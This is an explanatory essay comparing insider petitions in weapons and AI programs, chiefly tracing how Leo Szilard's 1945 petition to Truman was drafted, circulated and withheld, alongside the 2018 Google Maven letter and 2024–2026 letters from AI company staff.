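# Petitions and warnings by insiders in weapons and AI programs

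## What an insider petition is, and the letters compared

An insider petition is a written request or warning from a group of people who work, or worked, in the program it concerns. The best-known one is *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the American atomic bomb project asked Harry Truman in July 1945 to limit the use of the bomb against Japan. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 Google employees petitioned their chief executive in April 2018 to take the company out of a Pentagon drone program. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked the industry to let its staff speak about risks. In 2026, staff of rival AI companies signed two joint letters,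 "We Will Not Be Divided", on military uses of AI, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on the speed of AI development.

Outsiders can seldom check an insider's warning. They give it weight because of insider standing, the claim to be heard that comes from working in a program and knowing things outsiders cannot. People disagree about how much weight these warnings deserve, partly because signers sometimes hide their names and partly because employers and governments can punish them for signing.

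### Reports, expert letters and strikes

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. One person can do this alone, and the value lies in what they disclose, such as a test result or memo that a regulator can check. A petition needs several signers and a request, and it may contain no secrets. Truman already knew about the bomb when Szilard's group petitioned him with their view of what he should do with it.

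Journalists often confuse insider petitions with whistleblower reports. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the people behind the 2024 letter called their company reckless but offered few details. That would be a serious criticism of a whistleblower's report, but it is weaker here because the signers were asking for permission to give details. Readers still had to take the danger on trust.

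Outside experts also write public letters, and these can draw many more signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and collected more than 30,000 signatures. In 2018 more than 1,000 academics backed the Google staff with their own petition, and the philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in support of the staff. Academics could speak with authority about drone warfare and the laws of war, but not about what Google's engineers were building. Insiders and outsiders sometimes sign together, as in 2023, when professors and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

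Strikers and unions rely on leverage, meaning the labour, skills and reputation that staff can withhold to make an employer listen. A strike makes refusal expensive, and in many countries a recognised union can bargain under labour law, though OpenAI has no such union. Petitioners only ask, and the signers of the five letters compared here did not threaten to stop work. An employer may still see a long list of names as a threat, since each signer could resign, and about a dozen Google employees did resign in 2018.

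Petitions can also inform the signers about one another. "We Will Not Be Divided" accused the Pentagon of playing Google and OpenAI off against each other, and said this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was meant to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A confidential report to a regulator cannot do that.

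### The programs

The Manhattan Project was the wartime US program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it under Major General Leslie Groves. Physicists designed the weapon at Los Alamos, New Mexico, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the uranium and plutonium. The 1945 petition began at the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, in Chicago, where scientists had started the world's first artificial nuclear reactor in December 1942. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the job titles of Szilard and his co-signers, lists the future Nobel laureates Eugene Wigner and Robert Mulliken alongside junior chemists, a technician, a "computer" (then a job for a person who did calculations) and two soldiers.

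Project Maven is a Pentagon program, founded in 2017, that brings AI into military intelligence. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software finds and labels objects in the footage, such as vehicles or people, for analysts to check. Google supplied some of this technology until its staff protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor. The program now includes a much larger platform, Maven Smart System, on which an officer can select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

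A frontier AI company builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google does much of its AI research at Google DeepMind. Meta employs many of the other signers. These companies compete hard and hire from the same pool of workers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Neel Nanda, who signed the 2024 letter from Google DeepMind, had earlier worked at Anthropic. Their products have also involved them in Maven. Claude supplied the language-model features of Maven Smart System until a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to give up contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "Supply Chain Risk". The dispute prompted "We Will Not Be Divided".

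### Five letters side by side

| Letter | Addressee | Request | Signers | Named or anonymous | Secret or public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | President Truman | No atomic bombing of Japan unless it has seen detailed public surrender terms and refused them | 70 | All named | Secret | Never reached Truman; bombs fell on 6 and 9 August |
| Google letter on Maven, April 2018 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Cancel Maven; adopt a policy of never building warfare technology | About 4,000 | No names in the published text | Internal, then in the press | Google let the contract lapse and issued AI principles |
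| Right to warn, June 2024 | Frontier AI companies | Four commitments protecting staff who raise concerns about risk | 13 | 7 named, 6 anonymous | Public | Criticism for thin detail; debate over whistleblower law |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | Nearly 1,000 | About half named at an early count | Public | Both companies agreed to supply classified networks |
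| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | Support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,324 by 2 August | About three-quarters named at launch | Public | Lab chiefs endorsed a slower pace in September; President Trump pushed back |

The number of signers depends on the date of the count, and for the recent letters it rose quickly. Slashdot's *Google Workers Urge CEO To Pull Out of Pentagon AI Project* quotes a *New York Times* count of more than 3,100 for the Maven letter; the later figure was 4,000. "We Will Not Be Divided" had just over 200 signers in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, more than 450 in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and nearly 900 on 10 March in Fortune (2026). The highest count, almost a thousand, is in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google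 and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers on launch day, according to the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recorded 1,324 five days later.

A raw count also doesn't show how many people could have signed. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a tally by Andrew Trask that compared signatures on the July letter with LinkedIn headcounts. By that tally, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These figures are rough because Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for company names, and some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind. Even so, only a small minority of staff signed the most talked-about insider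 petition of 2026, and senior people were heavily represented among the signers.

Several of the requests were more moderate than their reputation suggests. Szilard and his co-signers accepted that the country might "in certain circumstances" have to use the bomb if Japan refused published terms, and asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities if it came to that. The signers of the July 2026 letter did not ask anyone to stop work. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the means to slow down later. The Google staff made the most absolute demands. They asked Pichai to cancel the project at once and, in the wording preserved in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018),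 to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

Specific requests make it easier to judge what happened afterwards. It is easy to check whether Google kept the Maven contract, but a government can "support an international effort" in many ways, and people could disagree about whether it had complied. The right-to-warn letter is hard to judge for another reason. Its signers asked a whole industry to make four commitments, so no single decision marks success or failure.

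The last column of the table lists events in chronological order, which does not establish cause. CSIS does attribute Google's withdrawal to the staff protests, although resignations and the academics' petition came in the same weeks. The win was also partial, since Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In 2026 the companies' classified-network deals came after "We Will Not Be Divided", but a supply deal does not by itself prove that a company gave up the two limits its staff cared about. In late April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers were still urging Pichai to refuse classified work altogether, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

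The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is the hardest to determine. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. That was more than six weeks after the letter, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) links the shift to a different event, an Anthropic researcher's resignation with a dire public warning. The letter may have made the agreement easier to reach, but it is hard to conclude more from the sequence alone.

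### Standing, anonymity and retaliation

All five cases raise three questions, the first of which is what insider standing adds to a warning. The usual argument for insiders' standing, made by Hilton and colleagues, is that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems and have only weak duties to share it, so staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But signers often ask for things their jobs do not equip them to judge. A Met Lab chemist knew a good deal about plutonium but had no special knowledge of whether Japan was about to surrender. An engineer who trains language models knows how fast they are improving but may know little about how to negotiate with China.

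Anonymity protects signers but makes their signatures harder to assess. In the right-to-warn letter, all four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while every named signer from OpenAI had already left. Organisers have tried to reduce this problem with verified anonymity, in which someone trusted confirms that the signer is an insider but keeps the name private. How well that works depends on who does the checking and what readers need to know, since a label such as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" doesn't show whether the signer is a safety researcher or an office manager.

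Retaliation is a penalty that an employer or government imposes because someone spoke out, such as dismissal, loss of a security clearance or loss of pay. Fear of it keeps some people from signing and makes the signatures of those who do sign more telling. Dannen found two lists in the archives, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and he concluded that officials used them against the signers. Staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were in a very different position, because Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it in statements quoted in ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,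 said his company had helped shape the wording. A letter like that may not be a warning to the employer, but by the definition used here it is still an insider petition because of who signed it, whether or not the bosses agreed.

### How far the cases compare

The cases are comparable because in each one people inside a technical program thought it endangered others who had no say in it, and wrote jointly to someone with the power to change course. Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* drew the nuclear parallel themselves in comments attached to it. Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared its possible acceleration to a runaway chain reaction.

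Szilard's group wrote under wartime secrecy, and anyone who showed the petition to a newspaper would have risked prosecution. Its signers could only send it up through the organisation whose plans they questioned. An AI employee, by contrast, is bound by commercial confidentiality. The employee's contract may include a non-disparagement agreement that forbids criticism of the company, and the company might try to withhold the employee's shares. Those penalties can be heavy, but the employee can still talk to a journalist or a legislator, or resign and join a competitor.

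The addressee matters as much. Truman could have decided the 1945 request on his own, since nobody else had an atomic bomb. Pichai could decide only what Google did, and Maven continued with Palantir. A company can grant its staff's request and the work can still go ahead elsewhere, which helps to explain why the signers of July 2026 wrote to Washington. They argued that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

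The signers also had different amounts of time. The 1945 petition was dated twenty days before the bombing of Hiroshima, whereas Google's staff had months to keep up the pressure, and AI employees have already written new letters. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed the right-to-warn letter and are also on the July 2026 list.

Another reason for caution in generalising from these five petitions is that they are the ones that became known. The government began to declassify the Szilard papers only in 1957, and the full petition first appeared in print in 1963. Any such list leaves out staff letters that managers dropped or that never left a company's internal network, so nobody can work out from the famous petitions how often insider petitions succeed.

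## How the 1945 petition was written, circulated and stopped

Szilard had done as much as anyone to get the bomb built. He drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic power seriously, and in January 1944 he was still pressing Washington to speed up the work. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biographical page from the US Department of Energy, he reasoned that the public would not grasp the bomb's power, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used it in the current war. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, which removed the danger that had driven him and many of his colleagues into the project, and he was collecting signatures against using the bomb on Japan.

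### Byrnes, the Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Szilard first tried to reach Roosevelt on his own. In March 1945 he wrote a long memorandum arguing that the United States was so vulnerable to atomic attack that it had to seek international control. Einstein again wrote him an introduction, telling Roosevelt "I have much confidence in Szilard's judgement" (quoted in CERN Courier). Roosevelt died on 12 April, before he and Szilard could meet. An aide then arranged for Szilard to see James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Byrnes flatly refused to share the memorandum with Truman.

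Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had meanwhile set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Scientists could speak to it through a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Met Lab director Arthur Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer of Los Alamos, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on its findings the next day, and *The Franck Report and Its Critics* traces the protests that followed to this briefing.

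Some scientists tried to change who represented them. Letters among Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library show that fifteen of them proposed on 6 June to add the chemist Harold Urey to the panel. On 11 June another nineteen, including Szilard and Wigner, told Stimson they were concerned that Urey was not on it. The panel still had four members when it reported five days later.

A Met Lab committee of seven wrote the best-known response. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee, which included Szilard, and Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the drafting. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that science could not protect Americans from atomic bombs. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. A monopoly on uranium would fail too, since a country as large as Russia was bound to have some.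 America's larger industry could build more bombs than its rivals, but that would not stop an enemy from hiding bombs in American cities and exploding them all at once. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and then suddenly used it.

The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the allies and the American public approved. If an agreement on international control looked unlikely, the committee preferred to delay even the demonstration, because an arms race would begin by "the morning after" it and the country would benefit from five or six more years of building up its stockpile.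 The committee therefore had an argument against a surprise attack whether or not an agreement was likely, but its advice on the demonstration depended on how likely one was, which it never estimated.

People often remember the Franck Report as a plea never to use the bomb. *False Dissenters* (*American Diplomacy*, 2001) blames this on the opinionated summaries Compton attached to the Met Lab's papers before he sent them to Washington. He complained in his summary of the Franck Report that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and that without its use the world would have no adequate warning about the next war.

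Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so he gave it to an assistant. It is uncertain whether Stimson read it, but he probably learned its main arguments, because his assistant George Harrison summarised them for him in a memorandum of 26 June, reproduced in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

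By then the Scientific Panel had given its own advice in a two-page paper of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted whatever military use would best bring about surrender. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did advise Stimson to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it.

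The panel also wrote that as scientists they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems. Franck's group had said much the same about itself. Both groups were insiders, but they gave Stimson opposite advice. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its plan. Rabinowitch later recalled the feeling at Chicago of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

### The drafts

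When the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard concluded that a test was close. He no longer expected to talk the government out of bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (Gest, 2001), a memoir by a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge and went through the archives decades later, includes Szilard's recollections.

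Szilard had strategic reasons as well as moral ones. In undated drafts of a letter to Stimson, he warned of an arms race with Russia and of bombs weighing less than a ton that could destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city. He left these arguments out of the first petition because he thought nobody could weigh them properly in a short text. Franck's committee had also just made the strategic argument at length, without success. A moral objection also required less knowledge from the signers, most of whom knew nothing about the plans of Russia or Japan.

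In the end, scientists at the two sites put their names to four different texts.

| Text | Signers | What had to happen before the United States used the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | 59 | Japan hears public terms and has a chance to surrender; if it refuses, the country might have to re-examine its position |
| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | Japan can surrender on terms that allow it a peaceful future; it receives convincing warnings of a new weapon; the allies share responsibility |
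| Oak Ridge, July (undated) | 67 | The government describes and demonstrates the bomb, and Japan has time to consider the consequences of refusing |
| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | Japan knows the detailed public terms and refuses them; Truman then decides in the light of his moral responsibilities |

In the blunt first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He pointed out that American planes were already bombing Japan with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He closed by asking Truman to rule out the bomb "in the present phase of the war". Earlier he had allowed an exception in case Japan refused publicly announced terms, but he left it out of the closing request.

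For the 17 July version he cut the passage on ruthlessness and the comparison with German bombing, and moved the exception into the request itself. He added paragraphs on the danger to all cities if rival powers held such weapons without control, and on America's obligation to show restraint because of its lead. These brought some of the strategic argument back into a petition he had first described as purely moral.

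The softer final version gained at least seventeen new signers, more than the rise from 59 to 70 suggests. Szilard's notes name some of the 59 people who signed the first version, and six of them, including Warren Johnson and Raymond Zirkle, are missing from the list of 70 under the final text. Wigner was probably one of the new signers, since the notes list him only under the second version. Nobody recorded why the six dropped out. They may have found the new text too weak or been away that week.

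In return, Szilard gave up the 3 July text's reference to "the destruction of Japanese cities". In the final petition he wrote only of "attacks" on Japan, and the cities he described as in danger were those of the United States and other nations after the war. A president who thought of the bomb as a weapon for military targets could have read the final version without learning otherwise.

The Oak Ridge petitions differed from Szilard's. The 18 people who signed on 13 July agreed with him "in essence" but replaced his last paragraph with their three conditions. The group of 67, who signed an undated text, did not mention surrender terms. They asked for a demonstration, partly because it would "heighten the effectiveness of the weapon in this war". Gest, who was one of them, thought that all the versions carried essentially the same message. That seems to overstate the agreement, because a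 person could sign the undated text while expecting, and even wanting, the Army to bomb Japan.

Sources disagree about how many people signed the final Chicago petition. Szilard said 67 when he handed it to Compton. Burr counts about 68, as does an Atomic Archive copy of the petition. In Szilard's recollections, the editors report finding 68 signatures on a copy he got back in 1957. *Szilard Petition*, from the museum that hosts Szilard (1945), credits him and "seventy other scientists", while the museum's page on the Franck Report gives 69. The list published with Szilard's text names 70 people, and the National Archives used the same figure when it exhibited the petition in 1989.

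Much of the confusion over the number of signatures probably comes from the petition's format. It was nine identical sheets with a different group of names on each, so anyone who missed a signature or two would get a slightly lower total. Szilard had also asked signers of the first version to sign two copies, and if he did the same again, the two sets may not have matched. The figure of 67 is especially confusing because 67 people also signed the undated text at Oak Ridge. The date varies too, since a transcription of the sheet Szilard signed is dated 14 July. The list of 70 is the safest count because anyone can check the names. Gest put the total for the 13 July, 17 July and undated Oak Ridge texts at about 152.

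### The argument for signing

Szilard sent the 3 July version to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). In it he admitted that the petition had little chance of influencing events, but he still thought it important that many scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record".

Szilard began with the guilt of ordinary Germans. Many Americans held them partly responsible for their government's crimes because they had not protested. These Americans rejected the excuse that protest would have achieved nothing, even though Germans who protested risked their lives and liberty. Szilard argued that scientists in Chicago could protest without such danger and so had less excuse for silence. By this argument, anyone who blames the Germans for keeping quiet has to judge himself by the same rule. A reader could still reject it by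 denying that an atomic attack on Japan was a wrong of the same sort.

Szilard's next reason was that the public did not know the bomb existed, so the people who worked on it "alone are in a position to form an opinion". He called them "a sample of the population", meaning ordinary citizens who happened to know about the bomb, and did not claim that they were experts on the war. This answers the Scientific Panel's point about competence, since on this view a technician's signature counts for as much as a Nobel laureate's. But people who work in a secret laboratory are not a representative sample of a country at war.

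Some Oak Ridge employees made this objection themselves. In a counter-petition to the management of Clinton Laboratories, a copy of which is in the UC San Diego Library file, they asked whether the men of the fighting forces were not also part of the nation. They wrote that "if we can save even a handful of American lives", the country should use the weapon at once, and they claimed to speak for most Americans, particularly those with sons and daughters in the Pacific. They had no better evidence of public opinion than Szilard, but they had the same access to the secret as the people who signed his petition and drew the opposite conclusion.

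The last reason Szilard gave for signing was that signers risked nothing worse than the "displeasure" of the people in charge. He was too optimistic, at least about his own risk. On 4 July, the date on Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask for evidence against him (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

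Few people could sign the petition because few knew what they were making. Groves compartmentalized the project, so workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that many employees had no idea they were working on a bomb. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of opinion across the project. Szilard claimed only that the signatures showed the attitude of "at least a substantial minority" of the scientists at one site.

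Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the Army stopped it. In one account that Gest quotes, a colonel "bawled out" Wigner. The officers objected that the petition revealed that the bomb was nearly ready. Its opening paragraph did put atomic bombs "in the hands of the Army", so any worker who read it would have learned the project's central secret. The counter-petition made the same complaint about security and warned that others would now feel free to broadcast their own opinions.

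The petition did not circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller to help, but Teller replied, "I decided to do nothing" (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, 1945). Teller wrote that their work was so terrible that no protest would save their souls. He saw no chance of outlawing any one weapon, and he thought the only hope was to convince the public that another war would be fatal. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose. Szilard had made a similar argument in 1944. Teller also denied that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists a say in its use.

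Many years later Teller said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little to exert political pressure of that kind, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Some writers say Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found that he only dissuaded Teller. The historian Martin Sherwin has suggested that Teller's views were never in conflict with Oppenheimer's. Teller's 1945 letter supports Sherwin, since it gives Teller's own reasons at length and does not mention Oppenheimer. Teller could have left the conversation out on purpose, but his later account also puts him in a better light.

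### From Chicago to the secret file

Szilard was reluctant to send the petition through the Army, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton for delivery to Washington. It was in a sealed envelope addressed to the president, with a request that only the person authorised to open the president's mail should open it. In a satirical story that Szilard published years later, he is tried as a war criminal. The prosecutor has the petition struck from the record and remarks that Szilard should have known better than to agree to that method of delivery.

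Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer under Groves. Szilard later said that the petition went off through the War Department on 24 July. On 25 July Nichols forwarded it to Groves with the other petitions and recommended that Groves send everything on to the president "with the proper comments". Nichols thought this would make it easier to keep politically minded scientists within proper channels. He also told Groves, based on a poll of Met Lab scientists, that the papers generally supported the existing plans.

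Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after Nichols had sent them and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Harrison put them in the secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave the reasons in a May 1946 memorandum that Gest reprints. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate chance to give their views through the Scientific Panel. He added that sending the petition to the White House would serve no useful purpose, "particularly since the President was not then in the country".

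Stimson's advisers did consider the question settled by then, but the other reasons were weaker. The panel had reported on 16 June, more than two weeks before anyone signed the first draft, so it could not have conveyed what the petitioners wanted. Truman's absence was a weak excuse because the War Department could easily reach the presidential party. On 17 July, Harrison had cabled news of the first atomic test to Stimson at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Stimson may not even have been abroad. Gest places him in Europe on 1 August in one passage but gives 30 July as the date of his return in another.

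Arneson also described the petition as urging the country not to use the bomb "in the present war", the same misreading that American Diplomacy traces to Compton. This misreading made the request look easier to dismiss than it was.

### The blocked letter to *Science*

After the atomic bombings, Szilard saw no reason to keep the petition secret. He told the Army that he would stop treating it as classified, and he later wrote that the Army had agreed. On 11 August he wrote to Captain J. H. McKinley at the Met Lab that he would feel free to release the text and the number of signers, but not their names, unless someone objected in writing by 5.30 p.m. on 13 August. He also offered to clear the matter with the White House himself.

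On 18 August, Szilard sent the full petition to the editor of the journal *Science* and proposed publishing it around 25 August if the White House had no objection. He explained that 67 scientists had signed it but that security rules prevented him from naming them. Readers would have had to take his word that the signers existed and worked on the project. On 25 August he telegraphed that he was "unable to release" the text.

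Groves wanted the petition to be secret again. Szilard refused to reclassify it on the basis of a telephone call and asked for the reasons in writing. The reply, dated 28 August, was stamped "Secret". As Szilard remembered it, the officer could not say what Groves was thinking but assumed he did not want readers to conclude that dissension among the scientists had slowed the work.

Szilard then wrote to Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, to complain that the Army had told him he would break his employment contract with the university if he disclosed the text. The Army defined "secret" to include information that might be "injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity". Szilard replied that Congress had adopted a very different definition in the Espionage Act, and that scientists should resist such coercion, though he wanted them to cooperate with the government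 voluntarily. The Army had also warned him by telephone that publishing any article on the problems arising from the bomb without its approval might break the same contract. He asked Hutchins whether the university would take the Army's side.

The dispute was over whether the public could learn that some of the bomb's makers had objected. Szilard's account does not suggest that the Army found a technical secret in the petition. Szilard did not oppose secrecy about the physics, and had warned against publishing the Smyth Report, the government's account of how the bomb was made.

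The Army was more flexible about the Franck Report. Rabinowitch asked for permission to publish it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a censored version that May. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares the versions and finds that the censors cut some passages for no technical reason. Wellerstein later recovered a sentence that someone had scratched out and typed over, in which the committee feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he is not certain of the word "nascent".

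The petition itself could have come out soon afterwards. In June 1946 the pacifist A. J. Muste wrote to the *Bulletin*'s editor that the War Department now seemed to leave publication to the signers, and he urged the journal to act. It is not clear why nobody published it then. Gest dates the petition's formal declassification to September 1958.

### If Truman had read it

Gest thought it lamentable that the petition never reached Truman, but he agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it. The documents that Burr collected mostly support this view. In April, Groves told Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Robert Norris, who has also studied these records, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science,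 Technology and Society, reports that the historian Alex Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman did not take part in the decision to use the bomb at all.

If these historians are right, the petition could have mattered only by prompting Truman to interfere with a plan already under way. Other historians, including Gar Alperovitz and Sherwin, believe he made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare. In that case, new information might have mattered more.

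Truman had already heard the petitioners' main idea. In June, Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, had sent him a memorandum arguing that the war would drag on unless the United States made clear that Japan could keep its emperor. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had separately proposed giving Japan a warning, although historians dispute whether he ever put this to Truman in person. Both men had rank and access to the president, and they knew more than the Met Lab scientists did about Japan or the naval war. It therefore seems unlikely that a petition from seventy scientists would have persuaded Truman when Grew had not.

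The petition's wording was a further problem. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan and promised that its soldiers could go home to peaceful and productive lives. Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed it two days later. Truman could therefore have read the petition on 1 August and concluded that he had already met its first request. Szilard might have replied that the terms were not "in detail" because they did not mention the emperor, but the petition did not mention him either.

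Two of the less famous texts would have been harder to satisfy. The 18 people who signed at Oak Ridge on 13 July had asked for convincing warnings of a new weapon, but the Potsdam Declaration threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning one. The 67 people who signed the other text had asked for a demonstration. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, so their request would probably have failed too, though it would at least have raised a question he could not consider settled.

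Earlier delivery would have helped a little. If Compton had sent the petition by air on 19 July, Truman could have read it a week before the declaration, while his advisers were still arguing over the emperor. But Byrnes, by then secretary of state, was inclined to reject any promise about the emperor and had already refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum.

The best case for the petition is that a few sentences about the annihilation of cities might have forced Truman to face what the bomb would do. He wrote in his diary at Potsdam that it would fall on military objectives, and Bernstein and Richard Frank have argued that he either misunderstood the weapon or was deceiving himself. Szilard included such sentences in his 3 July draft but removed them two weeks later to win more signatures.

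Blocking the petition's publication probably did more harm to the petitioners' cause than holding it for a week in Groves's office. Szilard told *U.S. News & World Report* in 1960 that he had never thought the petition likely to change the course of events. He had wanted the scientists to go on record, but the Army kept the petition secret for thirteen years. When Stimson published his influential defence of the bombings in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947, he did not mention the petition, and few of his readers could have known what it asked for. Gest suspects that the long secrecy was part of a campaign to protect the official justification. The evidence for a campaign is thin, given that the War Department allowed a censored Franck Report into print and seemed willing to release the petition in 1946.

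## What an insider's signature is worth as evidence

If an official had opened Szilard's envelope in time, he would have had to decide how much seventy signatures should change his mind. They could have carried weight because the signers knew facts almost nobody else did and had questioned their own organisation's plans at some risk to themselves. Access to the facts makes a signer more likely to be right, and taking a risk makes him more likely to be sincere, since people seldom risk much to say things they don't believe. A warning needs some of both, because a sincere chemist may know nothing about Japan and a well-informed manager may say only what helps his career.

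### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how arguing against his own interest affects a speaker's persuasiveness. They showed people statements about law enforcement, and varied whether the speaker was a criminal or a prosecutor and which side he took. The best-known result, repeated in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, is that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Readers had no reason to trust his character, but he would be worse off if he got his way, so the simplest explanation for his argument was that he believed it.

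Later researchers have generally found that speakers are less persuasive when they would profit from convincing the audience. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* describes a study of Brazilians after the far-right victory in the 2018 presidential election. Participants gave their views on the new president's economic policy and then read an economist's praise for it, and some were told that the economist wanted a government job. The researchers concluded that an ulterior motive reduces a speaker's persuasiveness less when the audience already agrees. If the same holds for insider petitions, a signer's grudge will matter less to people who already fear AI than to people who don't.

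It is also unclear how much a trusted source changes opinions. *When Do Sources Persuade* used an invented news outlet, so that nobody could have an existing opinion of it. Some participants were given a more credible portrayal of the outlet than others, and people were randomly assigned to read its opinion pieces. The more credible portrayal raised trust in the outlet for up to ten days. The extra trust made arguments somewhat more persuasive on the more partisan topics but not on a less politicised one, and the paper calls its findings mixed. The study varied the outlet's general credibility and not its self-interest, so it did not repeat the 1966 experiment. It does suggest that insider standing may change fewer minds than petitioners hope.

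It is also harder to tell what an AI employee stands to lose by signing a warning than what a criminal stands to lose from tougher law enforcement. An employee who warns that a model could be dangerous may annoy the employer, but is also telling investors that the model is powerful. A signer risks more by asking for something that would hurt the company, such as giving up a contract, than by describing an impressive danger in general terms.

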